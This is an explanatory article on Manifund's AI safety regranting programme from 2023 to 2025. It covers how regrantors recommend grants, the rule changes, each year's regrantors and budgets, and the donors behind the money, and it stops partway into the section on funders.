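# Manifund's AI safety regrantors, 2023 to 2025: who they were, what they could spend and who paid

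## What is a Manifund regrantor, and what may one do with a budget?

Manifund is a small American charity that passes donors' money to projects, most of them in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Since 2023 it has run a regranting programme, in which donors let individuals, called regrantors, choose the projects. Each regrantor gets a budget and decides alone which projects to recommend for a share of it. The money never belongs to the regrantor. Regrantors usually have day jobs in the field.

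Manifund grew out of Manifold Markets, a company whose site lets people bet play money on future events. According to Manifund's review of 2023, Manifold set up a nonprofit in 2022 so that users could turn their play money into donations to real charities. When the regranting programme opened, Manifund still described itself as the company's charitable arm. Its legal name was Manifold for Charity, and it had status under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so donors could deduct their gifts and the charity had to spend them on charitable purposes. At the end of 2023 its staff were Rachel Weinberg, who worked full-time, and Austin Chen, a founder of Manifold, who worked about half-time. Two people can check that a grant is legal but can't evaluate dozens of technical research proposals, and regranting means they don't have to.

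### One person instead of a committee

A regrantor can make a grant without anyone else's vote, whereas most funders in this field wait for applications, and several people may weigh each one. At the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which supports similar projects, fund managers score proposals and the fund pays for those whose average score is high enough, according to a former member of the LTFF who commented on Manifund's July 2023 launch post. Announcing the 2025 programme, Manifund argued that letting regrantors decide alone makes grants faster and more speculative, and allows them to offer money to people who haven't thought of asking. Manifund's *OpenPhil Grant Application*, a 2023 request for money from the large US funder Open Philanthropy, described the time of central grantmakers as a bottleneck that the charity hoped to relieve.

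The former LTFF member liked averaging votes and reported doing better work in a team. Chen replied that teams take effort to coordinate, that he would lean towards speed for grants under about $20,000, and that voting made sense above some threshold, perhaps $100,000. Regrantors have since made grants above that threshold on their own authority. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models, gave $200,000 to the research group Forethought in February 2026, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, a dashboard of every grant in the programme. Four other regrantors also gave to Forethought that month, but the published rules did not require Nanda to get their agreement.

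Joel Becker, a regrantor with a $50,000 budget in 2023, wrote in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* that he expected one regrantor's grants to get worse faster than a central grantmaker's would, because one person only hears about so many projects. In the discussion below the post, he estimated that Manifund was using knowledge he had and others lacked for around his first $10,000 of grants, and was relying on his taste after that. He still thought his later grants were worth making, and estimated that he could have placed more than $400,000. But he was uneasy that over 30% of Manifund's funding had gone to three recipients that, in his view, gained little from the regranting model: the training programme MATS, the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, and the LTFF, where a committee decides how to grant the money.

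### The Future Fund's version

Manifund copied its regranting model from the Future Fund, a foundation backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The Future Fund announced the programme in February 2022 with a first group of 21 regrantors, whose budgets were typically between $250,000 and a few million dollars and expired after six months. The foundation screened their recommendations for possible harm, conflicts of interest and fit with its charitable status. It was less willing to approve money for organisations already supported by funders in effective altruism, the movement behind much of AI safety's funding. It did not plan to publish the regrantors' names. Chen and his colleagues knew the system as recipients, because Manifold's first investment round had begun with an offer from one of the regrantors.

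The Future Fund ended when FTX collapsed in November 2022. Grant decisions across the field slowed down, which was partly why Manifund started its own programme in 2023. Manifund had about $2 million to give out, compared with the roughly $100 million it estimated the Future Fund had distributed in six months. Apart from scale, the main difference was openness. Anyone could add money to a regrantor's budget, and Manifund published each grant with the names of the regrantor and recipient, the amount, a project description and the regrantor's reasons. It advised people whose projects needed privacy to apply elsewhere.

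### The path of a grant

One of Becker's grants is a convenient one to follow. In October 2023 he gave $7,200 to Robert Long, a researcher on AI consciousness.

Donors give money to Manifund and can let it divide the money among regrantors, raise a particular regrantor's budget or nominate someone new. Manifund's *Ways to give* lists the first option as "general regranting", which pays for new regrantors and for top-ups to those with strong records. Manifund asks large donors for an extra 5% towards its running costs. Becker's budget came from Manifund's general funds because that year's main donor had paid only for the larger budgets.

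Some grants start with the regrantor. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes how Becker funded Long, who was wondering whether to ask AI companies for a desk and access to their models so that he could study whether such systems might be conscious. Becker found Long's hesitation preposterous and paid for five weeks of his time, so that Long could do research instead of applying for jobs. Becker says Long would not have asked for funding without him. Other grants start on Manifund's website, where anyone can post a proposal for regrantors and the public to fund, much as on Kickstarter. Chen spent half of his regranting budget on such proposals.

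The regrantor enters the grant on the site and writes a public explanation. Manifund's staff check that the grant is legitimate, legal and within the charity's mission. They mostly rely on the regrantor to judge the project's quality. Manifund admitted in its 2023 review that regrantors' decisions rest on expertise that its staff don't have. If the staff approve the grant, the money goes to the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient withdraws it.

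Many recipients are individuals or new groups without charitable status, so donors can't easily make tax-deductible gifts to them. According to Manifund's 2026 post *Why self-fund your regranting*, Manifund gets the grant agreement signed, makes the bank transfer and acts as the recipient's fiscal sponsor, meaning the registered charity that receives the money and answers for it.

In 2023 Manifund expected all this to take less than two weeks from the first conversation. By 2025 it claimed that it could, when needed, get money into a recipient's bank account less than a week after a recommendation. These are Manifund's own figures, published without a distribution of waiting times. One recipient commented under Becker's post that Manifund had been prompt, while other funders had paid as much as nine months late.

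### The limits

Subject to those steps, regrantors can give money to registered charities, individuals and, after further checks, companies. Manifund sets no official limits on cause. Early grants listed by Manifund included $13,000 for Rachel Freedman's medical expenses and PhD salary, and $2,500 to Vipul Naik for a donations website he had already built. The dashboard's 2025 list includes an AI safety musical and $5,000 for a project on organ donation eligibility.

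Regrantors can also use their budgets to buy stakes in companies. In 2023 Chen and another regrantor put $40,000 into Lantern Bioworks, a start-up working on bacteria meant to prevent tooth decay, through an agreement that converts into shares later. Manifund said in 2026 that its general policy is to return any proceeds to the regrantor's account on the site for use in further grants.

Manifund's published rules set the firmer limits. An older, undated programme page gives a first version, which Manifund had revised by March 2025.

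| Rule | Older page | March 2025 page |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Regrantors "independently make grant decisions" | Regrantors recommend; Manifund reviews and pays |
| Veto | Manifund may refuse any grant but will "strongly defer" | Manifund may refuse any grant and expects to "often defer" |
| Politics | No donations to political campaigns | "Generally" none to political campaigns or lobbying |
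| Regrantor's own projects | Allowed, with more scrutiny | Allowed in certain circumstances, with a more rigorous bar |
| Regrantor's own salary | No rule | Generally not allowed |

The salary rule is the most consequential change. Under the older wording, a regrantor could in principle have funded their own project and drawn pay from it, with extra scrutiny from a very small staff as the only safeguard. The later wording mostly prevents this, though the word "generally" allows exceptions that Manifund doesn't define. It also extends the rule on regrantors' own projects to any project they advise or are otherwise involved with.

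The change from "decisions" to recommendations probably matters less than it looks, because Manifund had screened every grant from the start and a US charity has to keep final control of its money whatever it tells its advisers. The softer "generally" in the wording on politics also changes less than it seems to. It can only really make room for lobbying, since US law forbids a 501(c)(3) charity to intervene in election campaigns but permits limited lobbying. The March 2025 description of the programme was still in place a year later, judging by the copy of the page that Longterm Wiki's *Manifund Regranting Program* saved on 20 March 2026.

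Neither set of rules covers how a regrantor should handle grants to friends or colleagues. Some regrantors chose not to fund projects where they had a conflict of interest. In 2023 Becker had a conflict with the recipients of a biosecurity project, so he gave nothing himself and passed the idea to another regrantor, Gavriel Kleinwaks, who funded it with $41,700. Others disclosed a connection and gave anyway. Lauren Mangla gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, and noted that her employer was working with Lightcone on new projects.

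It is hard to tell how often Manifund uses its veto. Manifund described two refusals in its 2023 review. It would otherwise have approved both grants, but regrantors had recommended more in the last weeks of the year than the pool could cover. So a budget was not quite a guarantee of funding, at least that year. Manifund also raised the budget of Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, because he was making so many grants.

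### Pay

Manifund didn't pay its regrantors in 2023. The Future Fund had paid its regrantors based on the quality and volume of their grants. When asked about this under the launch post, Chen said Manifund had gone back and forth on whether to pay. He saw no obviously right way to do it, whether by grant, by hour or by commission, and he suspected that the Future Fund's scheme had created bad incentives and looked bad. Manifund would launch first and revisit the question later.

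In its 2025 announcement, Manifund asked regrantors for five or more hours a month, and it repeated the figure in its 2026 post *Who we'd like as regrantors*. Neither post mentions a fee, so the work has probably stayed unpaid, though neither says so explicitly. The work can take more than five hours a month. Becker estimated that his budget would have taken him about 59 hours over some five months, with a plausible range of 42 to 85, excluding the extra time he spent because he enjoyed it.

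### What counts as a year

Manifund has run the programme every year since 2023, but its budget years don't match calendar years. The first round covered the second half of 2023 and was to end when the pool ran out or after six months. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, was among the regrantors who used up their 2023 budgets at the last minute. Manifund dates his $190,000 grant for a test of hazardous knowledge in AI models to January 2024, but the money probably came from his 2023 budget.

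The 2025 cycle matches the calendar year even less closely. Manifund's dashboard lists it as running from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, and its 146 grants date from April 2025 to June 2026, a span of fifteen months. Nanda's $200,000 for Forethought counts as a 2025 grant although he made it in February 2026. Grants dated 2026 account for about $840,000 of the $2.0 million that Manifund reports for the cycle, or a little over two-fifths. Anyone comparing Manifund's 2025 cycle with another funder's calendar year would have to exclude those grants first.

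## Who were the regrantors in 2023, and how much could each direct?

At least 17 people held a regranting budget from Manifund in 2023. Five large regrantors could each direct up to about $400,000, and the small regrantors had about $50,000 each. In its review of the year, Manifund counted 16 regrantors, five large and eleven small. The seventeenth, who used the pseudonym Qualy the Lightbulb, withdrew about a month after the launch.

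For most regrantors, the only known starting budget is the standard amount for their tier, marked "about" here. The four exact figures are individual budgets that Manifund or the regrantor stated.

| Name | Work in 2023 | Tier | Starting budget | Changes during 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | Large | Up to about $400,000 | Gained $50,000 around the start of August |
| Tristan Hume | Anthropic | Large (inferred) | Up to about $400,000 | None known |
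| Dan Hendrycks | Center for AI Safety | Large | Up to about $400,000 | None known |
| Adam Gleave | FAR AI | Large | Up to about $400,000 | None known |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | OpenAI | Large | Up to about $400,000 | None known |
| Marcus Abramovitch | Ran a cryptocurrency fund | Small | About $50,000 | Gained $50,000 around the start of August |
| Austin Chen | Manifold and Manifund | Small | $50,000 | None known |
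| Rachel Weinberg | Manifund | Small | $50,000 | None known |
| Gavriel Kleinwaks | 1Day Sooner | Small | $50,000 | None known |
| Isaak Freeman | Probably a student | Small | About $50,000 | None known |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Writer | Small | About $50,000 | None known |
| Ted Suzman | ARC Evals | Small (inferred) | About $50,000 | None known |
| Qualy the Lightbulb | Unknown | Small (inferred) | About $50,000 | Withdrew around the start of August |
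| Renan Araujo | Rethink Priorities | Small | About $50,000 | Joined in July |
| Joel Becker | Employer unknown | Small | $50,000 | Joined in July |
| Ryan Kidd | MATS | Small | About $50,000 | Joined around the start of August |
| Nuño Sempere | Researcher and forecaster | Small | About $50,000 | Joined after the launch, date unknown |

The job descriptions for Abramovitch, Freeman and Sempere are less certain because they come from undated profiles on Manifund's site, which may have changed since 2023. Aschenbrenner's profile, for example, now describes him as an investor at Situational Awareness, a firm he founded after leaving OpenAI. In its 2023 application to Open Philanthropy, Manifund listed OpenAI among the regrantors' employers.

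### The five large budgets

Four of the five large regrantors are easy to identify from Manifund's review. Manifund described Hubinger as the most active of them and reported that he, Hendrycks and Gleave used up the rest of the large pool at the end of the year. It also listed a $400,000 grant by Aschenbrenner among the large tier's highlights.

Hume must have been the fifth large regrantor. Manifund didn't assign him to a tier in the review, but he directed $150,000 to MATS, which is three times a small regrantor's whole budget and more than a third of the money Manifund had for all eleven small regrantors.

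A budget of this size let one regrantor fund a project alone. Aschenbrenner gave all of his $400,000 to cover computing and other costs for research projects that Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, was mentoring. He gave $200,000 at first and another $200,000 two months later, after seeing the progress and learning that the projects still needed money.

It isn't clear that all five started with $400,000. Manifund called them the "$400k regrantors" in the comments under its launch post, but in the review it gave that figure as a maximum and put the large pool at $1.4 million, an average of $280,000 each. Five budgets of $400,000 would come to $2 million, so either Manifund promised more than it had, expecting some regrantors to underspend, or some of the five had less than the maximum.

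Hubinger's case makes the second explanation a bit more likely, at least for him. Manifund raised his budget by $50,000 about a month after the launch. If he had started at the maximum, the increase would have taken him to about $450,000, above the limit Manifund later gave for the tier. But Manifund's figures are approximate, and it may have made an exception for him.

### Why Manifund added a second tier

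The anonymous donor, D, had nominated the five large regrantors. Manifund chose more regrantors itself because it thought a larger group would fund a wider range of projects and give each regrantor more people to discuss grants with.

Because Manifund chose the regrantors itself, it could also take chances on people with little or no record as grantmakers. The review calls this "hits-based delegating", after hits-based giving, in which a donor accepts many failures to get a few large successes. Chen said under the launch post that the programme was meant to let people build a record while the stakes were small. He said Manifund might even prefer newcomers, since experienced grantmakers could probably find money for good projects anyway.

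Some commenters thought $50,000 was too much for Chen and Weinberg, who had taken budgets mainly to test their own site, and one suggested $10,000. Chen replied that $10,000 would cover one or two months of someone's salary, or about one grant. That seems to me a fair point about learning to regrant, but it doesn't settle whether the people building the site needed $50,000 to learn it.

A $50,000 budget limited what regrantors could fund. Kleinwaks, who worked at the charity 1Day Sooner, spent more than four-fifths of hers on the biosecurity project that Becker had passed on to her. She wrote in her explanation of the grant that the project was small enough for her to fund in full. Becker had hoped that asking his network for recommendations would give him an edge, but only one of his grants came about that way. One possible reason he gave in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*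 was that a fraction of a $50,000 budget was too little for the kinds of recommendations he had in mind.

Small budgets worked better for very small grants. Becker and Araujo set up the Aurora Scholarship for people who were Chinese nationals or had lived in China, and invited nine people to apply. Each scholarship paid $2,400 to $4,800 for a research project on technical AI safety or AI governance. Nine scholarships at the maximum would have cost $43,200, less than one small budget. The two regrantors each paid $1,500 for one applicant's project, an explainer on China's national computer emergency response team.

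Small regrantors could also contribute to larger grants. Between August and December 2023, Hume, Hubinger and Abramovitch together gave $335,000 to Apollo Research, according to Manifund's 2026 post on the programme. Abramovitch had at most about $100,000 to regrant, even after his increase, so the two large regrantors, Hume and Hubinger, probably gave at least $235,000 of this.

The second tier partly produced the discussion Manifund wanted. Manifund found that the small regrantors talked and coordinated with one another more than the large ones did, but the regrantors' online channel went quieter after a lively first couple of months. There is better evidence that the tier widened the range of grants. Kleinwaks was the only regrantor focused on biosecurity, and Chen and Freeman invested in Lantern Bioworks from their small budgets. Abramovitch was also recommending a project to stun shrimp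 electrically, to reduce their suffering.

In its review, Manifund gave the small tier 8 out of 10 and the large tier 7. I wouldn't put much weight on the difference, because Chen and Weinberg, who wrote the review, both held small budgets.

### Joining, leaving and top-ups

In its first weekly update after the launch, Manifund reported 15 applications to become a regrantor. It had accepted two applicants, Araujo and Becker, and shortlisted four more. Araujo helped start new projects at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, and Manifund valued his contacts in Southeast Asia, India and South America. Becker had run several projects in effective altruism and had once been the most profitable forecaster on Manifold.

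Around the start of August, Manifund added Kidd, who co-directed MATS, and announced that Qualy was leaving for personal reasons. Little else about Qualy's time as a regrantor is public. In a 2026 post about possible regrantors, Manifund said it was happy with all its past regrantors, "possibly excepting Qualy the Lightbulb". This reads as a joke, so I wouldn't treat it as evidence about Qualy's grants.

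Manifund announced increases of $50,000 each for Abramovitch and Hubinger at the same time, in recognition of the grants they had started. This roughly doubled the amount Abramovitch could direct. If Hubinger had started with $400,000, it raised his budget by an eighth.

Manifund argued in its Open Philanthropy application that top-ups for regrantors who had done well would encourage good grants and give more money to people with a good record. The size of a regrantor's budget would also become a rough measure of that record. Only two increases are known from 2023, so budget size is of little use as a measure for that year.

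Money could also move between regrantors. Chen wrote in July that Weinberg might pass part of her remaining budget to someone else, but Manifund's review doesn't mention whether she did.

Manifund had more candidates than it could fund. A week after the launch, it was trying to raise money for a waiting list that included specialists in catastrophe preparedness, European AI policy and campaigning for a moratorium on AI. It still had a waiting list when it applied to Open Philanthropy. Sempere (2023) posted a copy of that application on his blog, dated 5 September. By then, Manifund was getting about one strong new candidate a week, and it hoped to offer these candidates budgets of between $50,000 and $400,000.

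### Twelve, fourteen or sixteen regrantors

Manifund put the size of the cohort at about 12 on its programme page, 14 in an almost identical sentence in the launch post, and 16 in the review.

Most of the difference comes from people joining and leaving. Four of the 16 regrantors in the review, Araujo, Becker, Kidd and Sempere, joined after the launch. That leaves 12, the number on the programme page. Qualy, who was there at the launch but left before the review, brings the total to 13.

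One of the launch post's 14 regrantors is still unaccounted for. Most likely, someone else dropped out early without an announcement, in which case 18 people held budgets at some point in 2023. Manifund acknowledged in its review that some regrantors had been inactive or had withdrawn, and Qualy's is the only departure it is known to have announced. Alternatively, Manifund may have miscounted, or counted someone who never took up the offer.

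This arithmetic holds only if Suzman was one of the 16. He worked at ARC Evals, which tested AI models for dangerous abilities and later became METR. An older copy of Manifund's user list begins with 16 regrantors, which matches the review's count if Suzman is included and Qualy is left out. But the list is weak evidence by itself, because it isn't tied to a year. A later copy still has Suzman near the top, among people who became regrantors after 2023 and an apparent test account named Lorem Ipsum.

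The Open Philanthropy application, which Manifund wrote in 2023, is better evidence. It lists ARC Evals among the places where Manifund's regrantors worked, and Suzman is the only one known to have worked there at the time. He almost certainly held a small budget, but how he used it is unclear because the review mentions neither him nor any grant he made.

### $1.8, $1.9 or $2 million

The funding totals differ for similar reasons. At the launch, Manifund planned to give out about $2 million, with $1.5 million from D and smaller grants from other funders. In the review, it put the two pools at $1.4 million and $400,000, for a total of $1.8 million. Between the launch and the review, Manifund wrote in an application to the start-up investor Y Combinator that it had worked with an anonymous donor to distribute about $1.9 million to regrantors.

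The middle figure equals D's original $1.5 million plus the $400,000 for small regrantors, which may be how Manifund calculated it. The review doesn't explain why the large pool was $100,000 smaller than D's contribution. The rest of the gap between the first plan and the review probably comes from rounding, or from Manifund having less money for the small tier than it had expected.

Manifund's grant totals fit the middle figure best. Manifund reported $2.012 million in grants for 2023, of which $95,000 came from donors who weren't regrantors. Regrantors therefore directed about $1.92 million, so $1.9 million is probably the best single figure for the cohort's combined budget. The large regrantors had more than three-quarters of it.

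The individual budgets add up to much more. Five at $400,000 and eleven at $50,000 come to $2.55 million, before any top-ups. Manifund explained that it had set the small budgets expecting some people not to use their money. Those eleven budgets came to $550,000 against a pool of $400,000, so the plan required about a quarter of the budgeted money to go unused.

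## Who were the regrantors in 2024 and 2025, and how much could each direct?

Thirteen people had a listed budget in Manifund's 2025 programme. The budgets ranged from $100,000 to $350,000 and totalled $1.75 million. The record for 2024 is much less complete. At least six people regranted in that year's round, and the whole cohort gave away roughly $1.2 million.

### The missing list for 2024

Manifund's programme page has a tab for each year, but no trustworthy copy of the 2024 list has been found. A third-party wiki lists 13 regrantors and about $1.55 million for 2024, but those figures are unconfirmed and probably describe 2025.

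Longterm Wiki's *Funding Program* (2026), an entry on the 2024 programme, shows how the mix-up could have happened. It gives the year's total as $1.4 million. In April 2026 an AI model checked this against a source and found 13 budgets: one each of $350,000, $200,000 and $150,000, two of $125,000 and eight of $100,000. Manifund's 2025 list has exactly the same amounts. Manifund is very unlikely to have divided its money the same way two years running, especially as most of the 2025 regrantors were new.

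The page's layout is the most likely cause of the error. In the text copy that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026, the labels of the three tabs run together as "202320242025" above the names, so a program could easily attach the list to the wrong year. The AI model also added up the budgets wrongly, getting $1.575 million instead of $1.75 million.

### Who gave in 2024

Individual grants are better evidence. Manifund's 2025 cycle starts in April 2025, so grants made from January 2024 through March 2025 count here as 2024 grants.

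Manifund describes Becker as a regrantor in every year of the programme. He and Hubinger gave about $37,000 to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, between September 2023 and August 2024. At least one of them was still giving in the summer of 2024, but the published dates don't show who gave when, so it may not have been Hubinger.

In 2024 Nanda and Kidd made a smaller grant of $9,000 to Gavin Leech, a co-founder of the research consultancy Arb, to update his survey of AI safety research. Leech had asked for between $8,000 and $17,000. The grant was enough for the basic version, which he published that December. It is Nanda's first known grant as a regrantor. In January 2025 Kidd's profile on Manifund's site still showed a regranting budget, with $23,010 in pending offers.

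Three much larger grants come from regrantors who had held large budgets in 2023. Jesse Richardson, in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a review that Manifund published in spring 2025, used all three as examples of grants that suited the programme less well. Their dates need some working out:

- Hendrycks gave $250,000 to AI Frontiers, a publication run by his own organisation, the Center for AI Safety. An editor's note in the review calls his January 2024 grant for the WMDP benchmark an earlier one, and he made no grants in the 2025 cycle, so this one falls between the two.
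- Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, for a confidential pilot of a new test of AI models. By March 2025 Manifund was quoting his praise of Epoch on its programme page. He mentions FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that Epoch had released in November 2024, so the grant probably dates from that winter.
- Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French organisation working on AI risk management, in February 2025.

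All three men had used up their 2023 money by the end of that programme, so they must have received new budgets at least as large as these grants, unless Manifund found the money some other way.

| Regrantor | Best evidence for 2024 | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Dan Hendrycks | Grant to AI Frontiers | At least $250,000 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Grant to Epoch AI | At least $200,000 |
| Adam Gleave | Grant to SaferAI | At least $100,000 |
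| Joel Becker | Manifund counts him in every year | Unknown |
| Neel Nanda | Part of the $9,000 for Leech's survey | Unknown |
| Ryan Kidd | Part of the same $9,000 | Unknown |
| Evan Hubinger (probable) | Part of the ChinaTalk money | Unknown |

Manifund may have kept its 2023 budget tiers for this round. In its spring 2025 review, it still described budgets as running from $50,000 to $400,000, the same range as in 2023. Hendrycks and Aschenbrenner clearly had far more than $50,000. Nanda and Kidd's small joint grant would have fitted within the lower tier, though one small grant is weak evidence of how large their budgets were.

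### About $1.2 million

From the start of the programme to July 2026, Manifund distributed $5.1 million through regrants. About $1.9 million of that belongs to 2023 and about $2.0 million to the 2025 cycle. The remaining $1.2 million covers the fifteen months in between and is a rough total for the round.

The subtraction works only if the three figures cover the same things, and they may not. The 2023 figure comes from Manifund's review of that year, which also covered an open call for applications and a trial of impact certificates, a way of investing in charitable projects. If some of the $1.9 million went through those programmes, the 2024 estimate is too low. Using the $1.8 million that Manifund reported for its two regranting pools would raise it to $1.3 million.

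The estimate could also be too high. If Manifund left Hendrycks's $190,000 WMDP grant out of its 2023 total because of its January 2024 date, the remainder includes that grant, and the new money for 2024 was nearer $1.0 million. The published figures are also rounded to the nearest $100,000. A range of $1.0 million to $1.4 million is safer than a single number.

In its 2026 fundraising post, Manifund put its entire regranting budget to date at $5.2 million. Subtracting the dashboard's $2.1 million for 2025 and the $1.9 million for 2023 leaves $1.2 million for 2024, the same result as the calculation from grants. The two calculations share a 2023 figure, and Manifund may have drawn the others from the same records, so the match is more a check on the arithmetic than independent confirmation.

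Most of the estimate is money that reached projects, and regrantors may have had more than they used. Longterm Wiki's $1.4 million could therefore be the correct total for the 2024 budgets, even though the budgets found in the check were almost certainly for 2025. The three large grants by Hendrycks, Aschenbrenner and Gleave total $550,000, nearly half of the central estimate.

### The 2025 cohort

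In spring 2025 Manifund announced its first ten regrantors for the year, promised each at least $100,000 and said it was still looking for more regrantors. A January 2026 copy of the programme page lists nine of those ten and four others.

| Name | Work | Among the first ten? | Budget in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | Yes | $350,000 |
| Joel Becker | METR | Yes | $200,000 |
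| Gavin Leech | Arb Research | Yes | $150,000 |
| Richard Ngo | Independent researcher | Yes | $125,000 |
| Ethan Perez | Anthropic | No | $125,000 |
| Marcus Abramovitch | Former fund manager, at Mechanize by 2026 | No | $100,000 |
| Alexandra Bates | Employer unknown | No | $100,000 |
| Tamay Besiroglu | Mechanize | Yes | $100,000 |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Apollo Research | Yes | $100,000 |
| Ryan Kidd | MATS | No | $100,000 |
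| Thomas Larsen | AI Futures Project | Yes | $100,000 |
| Lauren Mangla | Constellation, later the AI Futures Project | Yes | $100,000 |
| Lisa Thiergart | SL5 Task Force | Yes | $100,000 |
| Aidan O'Gara | Longview | Yes | Not on the list |

Among the regrantors' employers, Mechanize is a start-up that aims to automate work with AI, and the AI Futures Project forecasts how AI will develop. Constellation runs a research centre for people in AI safety. The SL5 Task Force works on protecting AI systems from the most capable hackers, and Longview advises large donors.

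O'Gara already made grants for Longview, and Manifund explained in the announcement why it wanted him anyway. He made no grants in the 2025 cycle, and no public explanation is known for his absence from the later list. He may have turned down the budget or returned it unused.

The four additions probably didn't all join at once. Kidd gave about $65,000 in April 2025 alone, so he had money at the start of the cycle, either left over from 2024 or from a new budget that Manifund hadn't announced. Abramovitch made his first grant of the cycle, for $5,000, in May. Bates and Perez didn't give anything until January and February 2026, which suggests they joined late, though they could equally have held budgets for months without using them.

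Bates's budget also seems to have changed. The 20 March 2026 copy of the programme page lists it as $125,000. By then she had made two $50,000 grants, which together equalled her January budget. Manifund may have topped up her budget, as it has done for active regrantors before, but no announcement of this is known.

The January figures appear to have been real limits for at least some regrantors. When Hobbhahn gave $25,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure in December 2025, he described it as about half of what he had left. He had already given about $41,000 in that cycle, so he must have started with roughly $90,000 to $100,000. Larsen and Mangla each gave almost exactly $100,000 over the cycle.

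Manifund wrote in 2026 that a pool of 13 regrantors had given away $2 million in 2025. The January list also had 13 names, but two of them, Thiergart and Besiroglu, have no grants in the cycle, and three people who weren't on the list do. Two of those three, Sempere and Isaak Freeman, gave only $100 each, perhaps from what remained of their 2023 budgets. The third, Austin Chen, made 30 grants totaling about $92,000, which is close to a standard 2025 budget.

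### $2.25, $1.75 or $2.1 million

Manifund's money for 2025 comes to three different totals, depending on the source:

| Total | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| $2.25 million | Money raised "so far" | Spring 2025 |
| $1.75 million | The 13 listed budgets added together | January 2026 |
| $2.1 million | The cycle's budget on Manifund's dashboard | July 2026 |

The $2.25 million total that Manifund first announced was not the sum of individual budgets. Only ten regrantors were in place at the time, and ten budgets at the $100,000 minimum would have used less than half of the money. In a draft of the announcement, Manifund described the full amount as money "to distribute to these regrantors", but in the published version it said it was still recruiting others. By January it had added four people and lost one, and the listed budgets still did not account for $500,000 of the original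 total.

Top-ups probably account for much of that $500,000. In its 2026 fundraising post, Manifund said that with another $2 million it would run a "similar program" in which 10 to 15 regrantors each started with $100,000 and those making exciting grants got more. The post doesn't describe the 2025 arrangements directly, but if they worked the same way, Manifund would have held back some money at the start and handed it out during the year.

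The grants help explain the gap between $1.75 million and $2.1 million. Nanda, Becker and Kidd together directed over $350,000 more than their January budgets, and the list's total didn't include Chen's grants. Becker, for example, had given about $200,000, his entire listed budget, by the end of January 2026. In April he gave another $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a new AI safety group in Sydney, so he must have received more money in between.

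Nanda could direct at least $50,000 more than his listed budget. His grants in the cycle had passed $400,000 by the end of February, but the March copy of the page still listed his budget as $350,000. Either Manifund hadn't updated the page or he was also spending money left over from 2024.

The money raised exceeds the dashboard's budget by $150,000. The $2.25 million may have included the extra 5% that Manifund asks of large donors, which would have left about $2.14 million for grants, close to the dashboard's figure. But that contribution is supposed to come on top of the donation, and the wording of the draft announcement is also evidence against this explanation. No published source conclusively explains the difference.

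### A narrower spread

The 2025 budgets varied much less than those of 2023, mostly because Manifund had doubled the minimum. In January 2026 the largest was 3.5 times the smallest, down from about 8 times in 2023.

The listed budgets were also less concentrated in 2025. The five largest made up 54% of the total, down from more than three-quarters in 2023. Nanda alone had a fifth of the 2025 total. The gap between large and small budgets widened again during the cycle as some regrantors got extra money, but everyone on the list, unlike the small regrantors of 2023, could make a $50,000 grant and have at least $50,000 left.

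Manifund still hoped to use tiers in 2026. It aimed to raise $5 million, with starting budgets of $200,000 each for 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 each for another 20, a ratio of 4 to 1.

### Who stayed

Of the 17 people who held budgets in 2023, only Becker, Kidd and Abramovitch appear on the January 2026 list. All three started in the small tier. None of the five large regrantors of 2023 is on the list, although three of them were still giving in the 2024 round and Hubinger may have been too.

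| Regrantor | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joel Becker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ryan Kidd | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Marcus Abramovitch | Yes | Unknown | Yes |
| Austin Chen | Yes | Unknown | Made grants, not on the list |
| Neel Nanda | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dan Hendrycks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adam Gleave | Yes | Yes | No |
| Evan Hubinger | Yes | Probably | No |

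Hendrycks, Aschenbrenner and Gleave may have left because they were too busy. Manifund has never said that it dropped them, and in 2026 it named all three among the people it would be excited to have as regrantors. The three grants that Richardson thought less suitable were theirs, which could suggest a link to their departure, but Chen wrote in the same review that the grants weren't bad in themselves.

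Four returning regrantors, Nanda, Becker, Kidd and Abramovitch, had 43% of the listed total for 2025, and Nanda and Becker had the two largest budgets. Several of the newcomers had already been involved in work the programme funded. Leech had received the grant for his survey, and Perez had supervised the research projects that Aschenbrenner funded in 2023. Manifund also counts Besiroglu, Thiergart and Hobbhahn as former recipients, through the organisations where they worked at the time.

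These rosters are probably missing few names. Manifund's dashboard gives a total of 22 regrantors, although Manifund had given or offered budgets to at least 28 people. The lower number makes sense if it includes only people who made a grant. Fourteen made grants in the 2025 cycle, and eight others are known to have made grants earlier: the five large regrantors of 2023, plus Rachel Weinberg, Gavriel Kleinwaks and Renan Araujo. If Manifund counts this way, everyone who made a grant in 2024 is one of these 22 people.

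## Who supplied the money?

Manifund has publicly named the source of less than a tenth of its regranting money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) supplied most of the $400,000 behind the small budgets of 2023. D, a donor who remains anonymous, gave $1.5 million that year. Manifund hasn't said who paid for 2024 or 2025, which account for nearly two-thirds of the $5.2 million it had budgeted for regranting by 2026.

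| Pool | Amount | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, large regrantors | $1.5 million committed | D |
| 2023, small regrantors | About $400,000 | Manifund's own funds, mostly from SFF |
| 2024 | Roughly $1.2 million (estimate) | Unknown |
| 2025 | $2.25 million raised by spring 2025 | Unnamed donors |

### D and SFF

Someone introduced Manifund to D in May 2023, about two months before the launch. D liked the Future Fund's regranting programme and wanted to back regrantors of their own, with $1.5 million for the year. The offer suited Manifund, according to its review of 2023. Manifund already had a website, charitable status and a way of paying people from a round of small forecasting grants, and it was in a lull while those projects finished.

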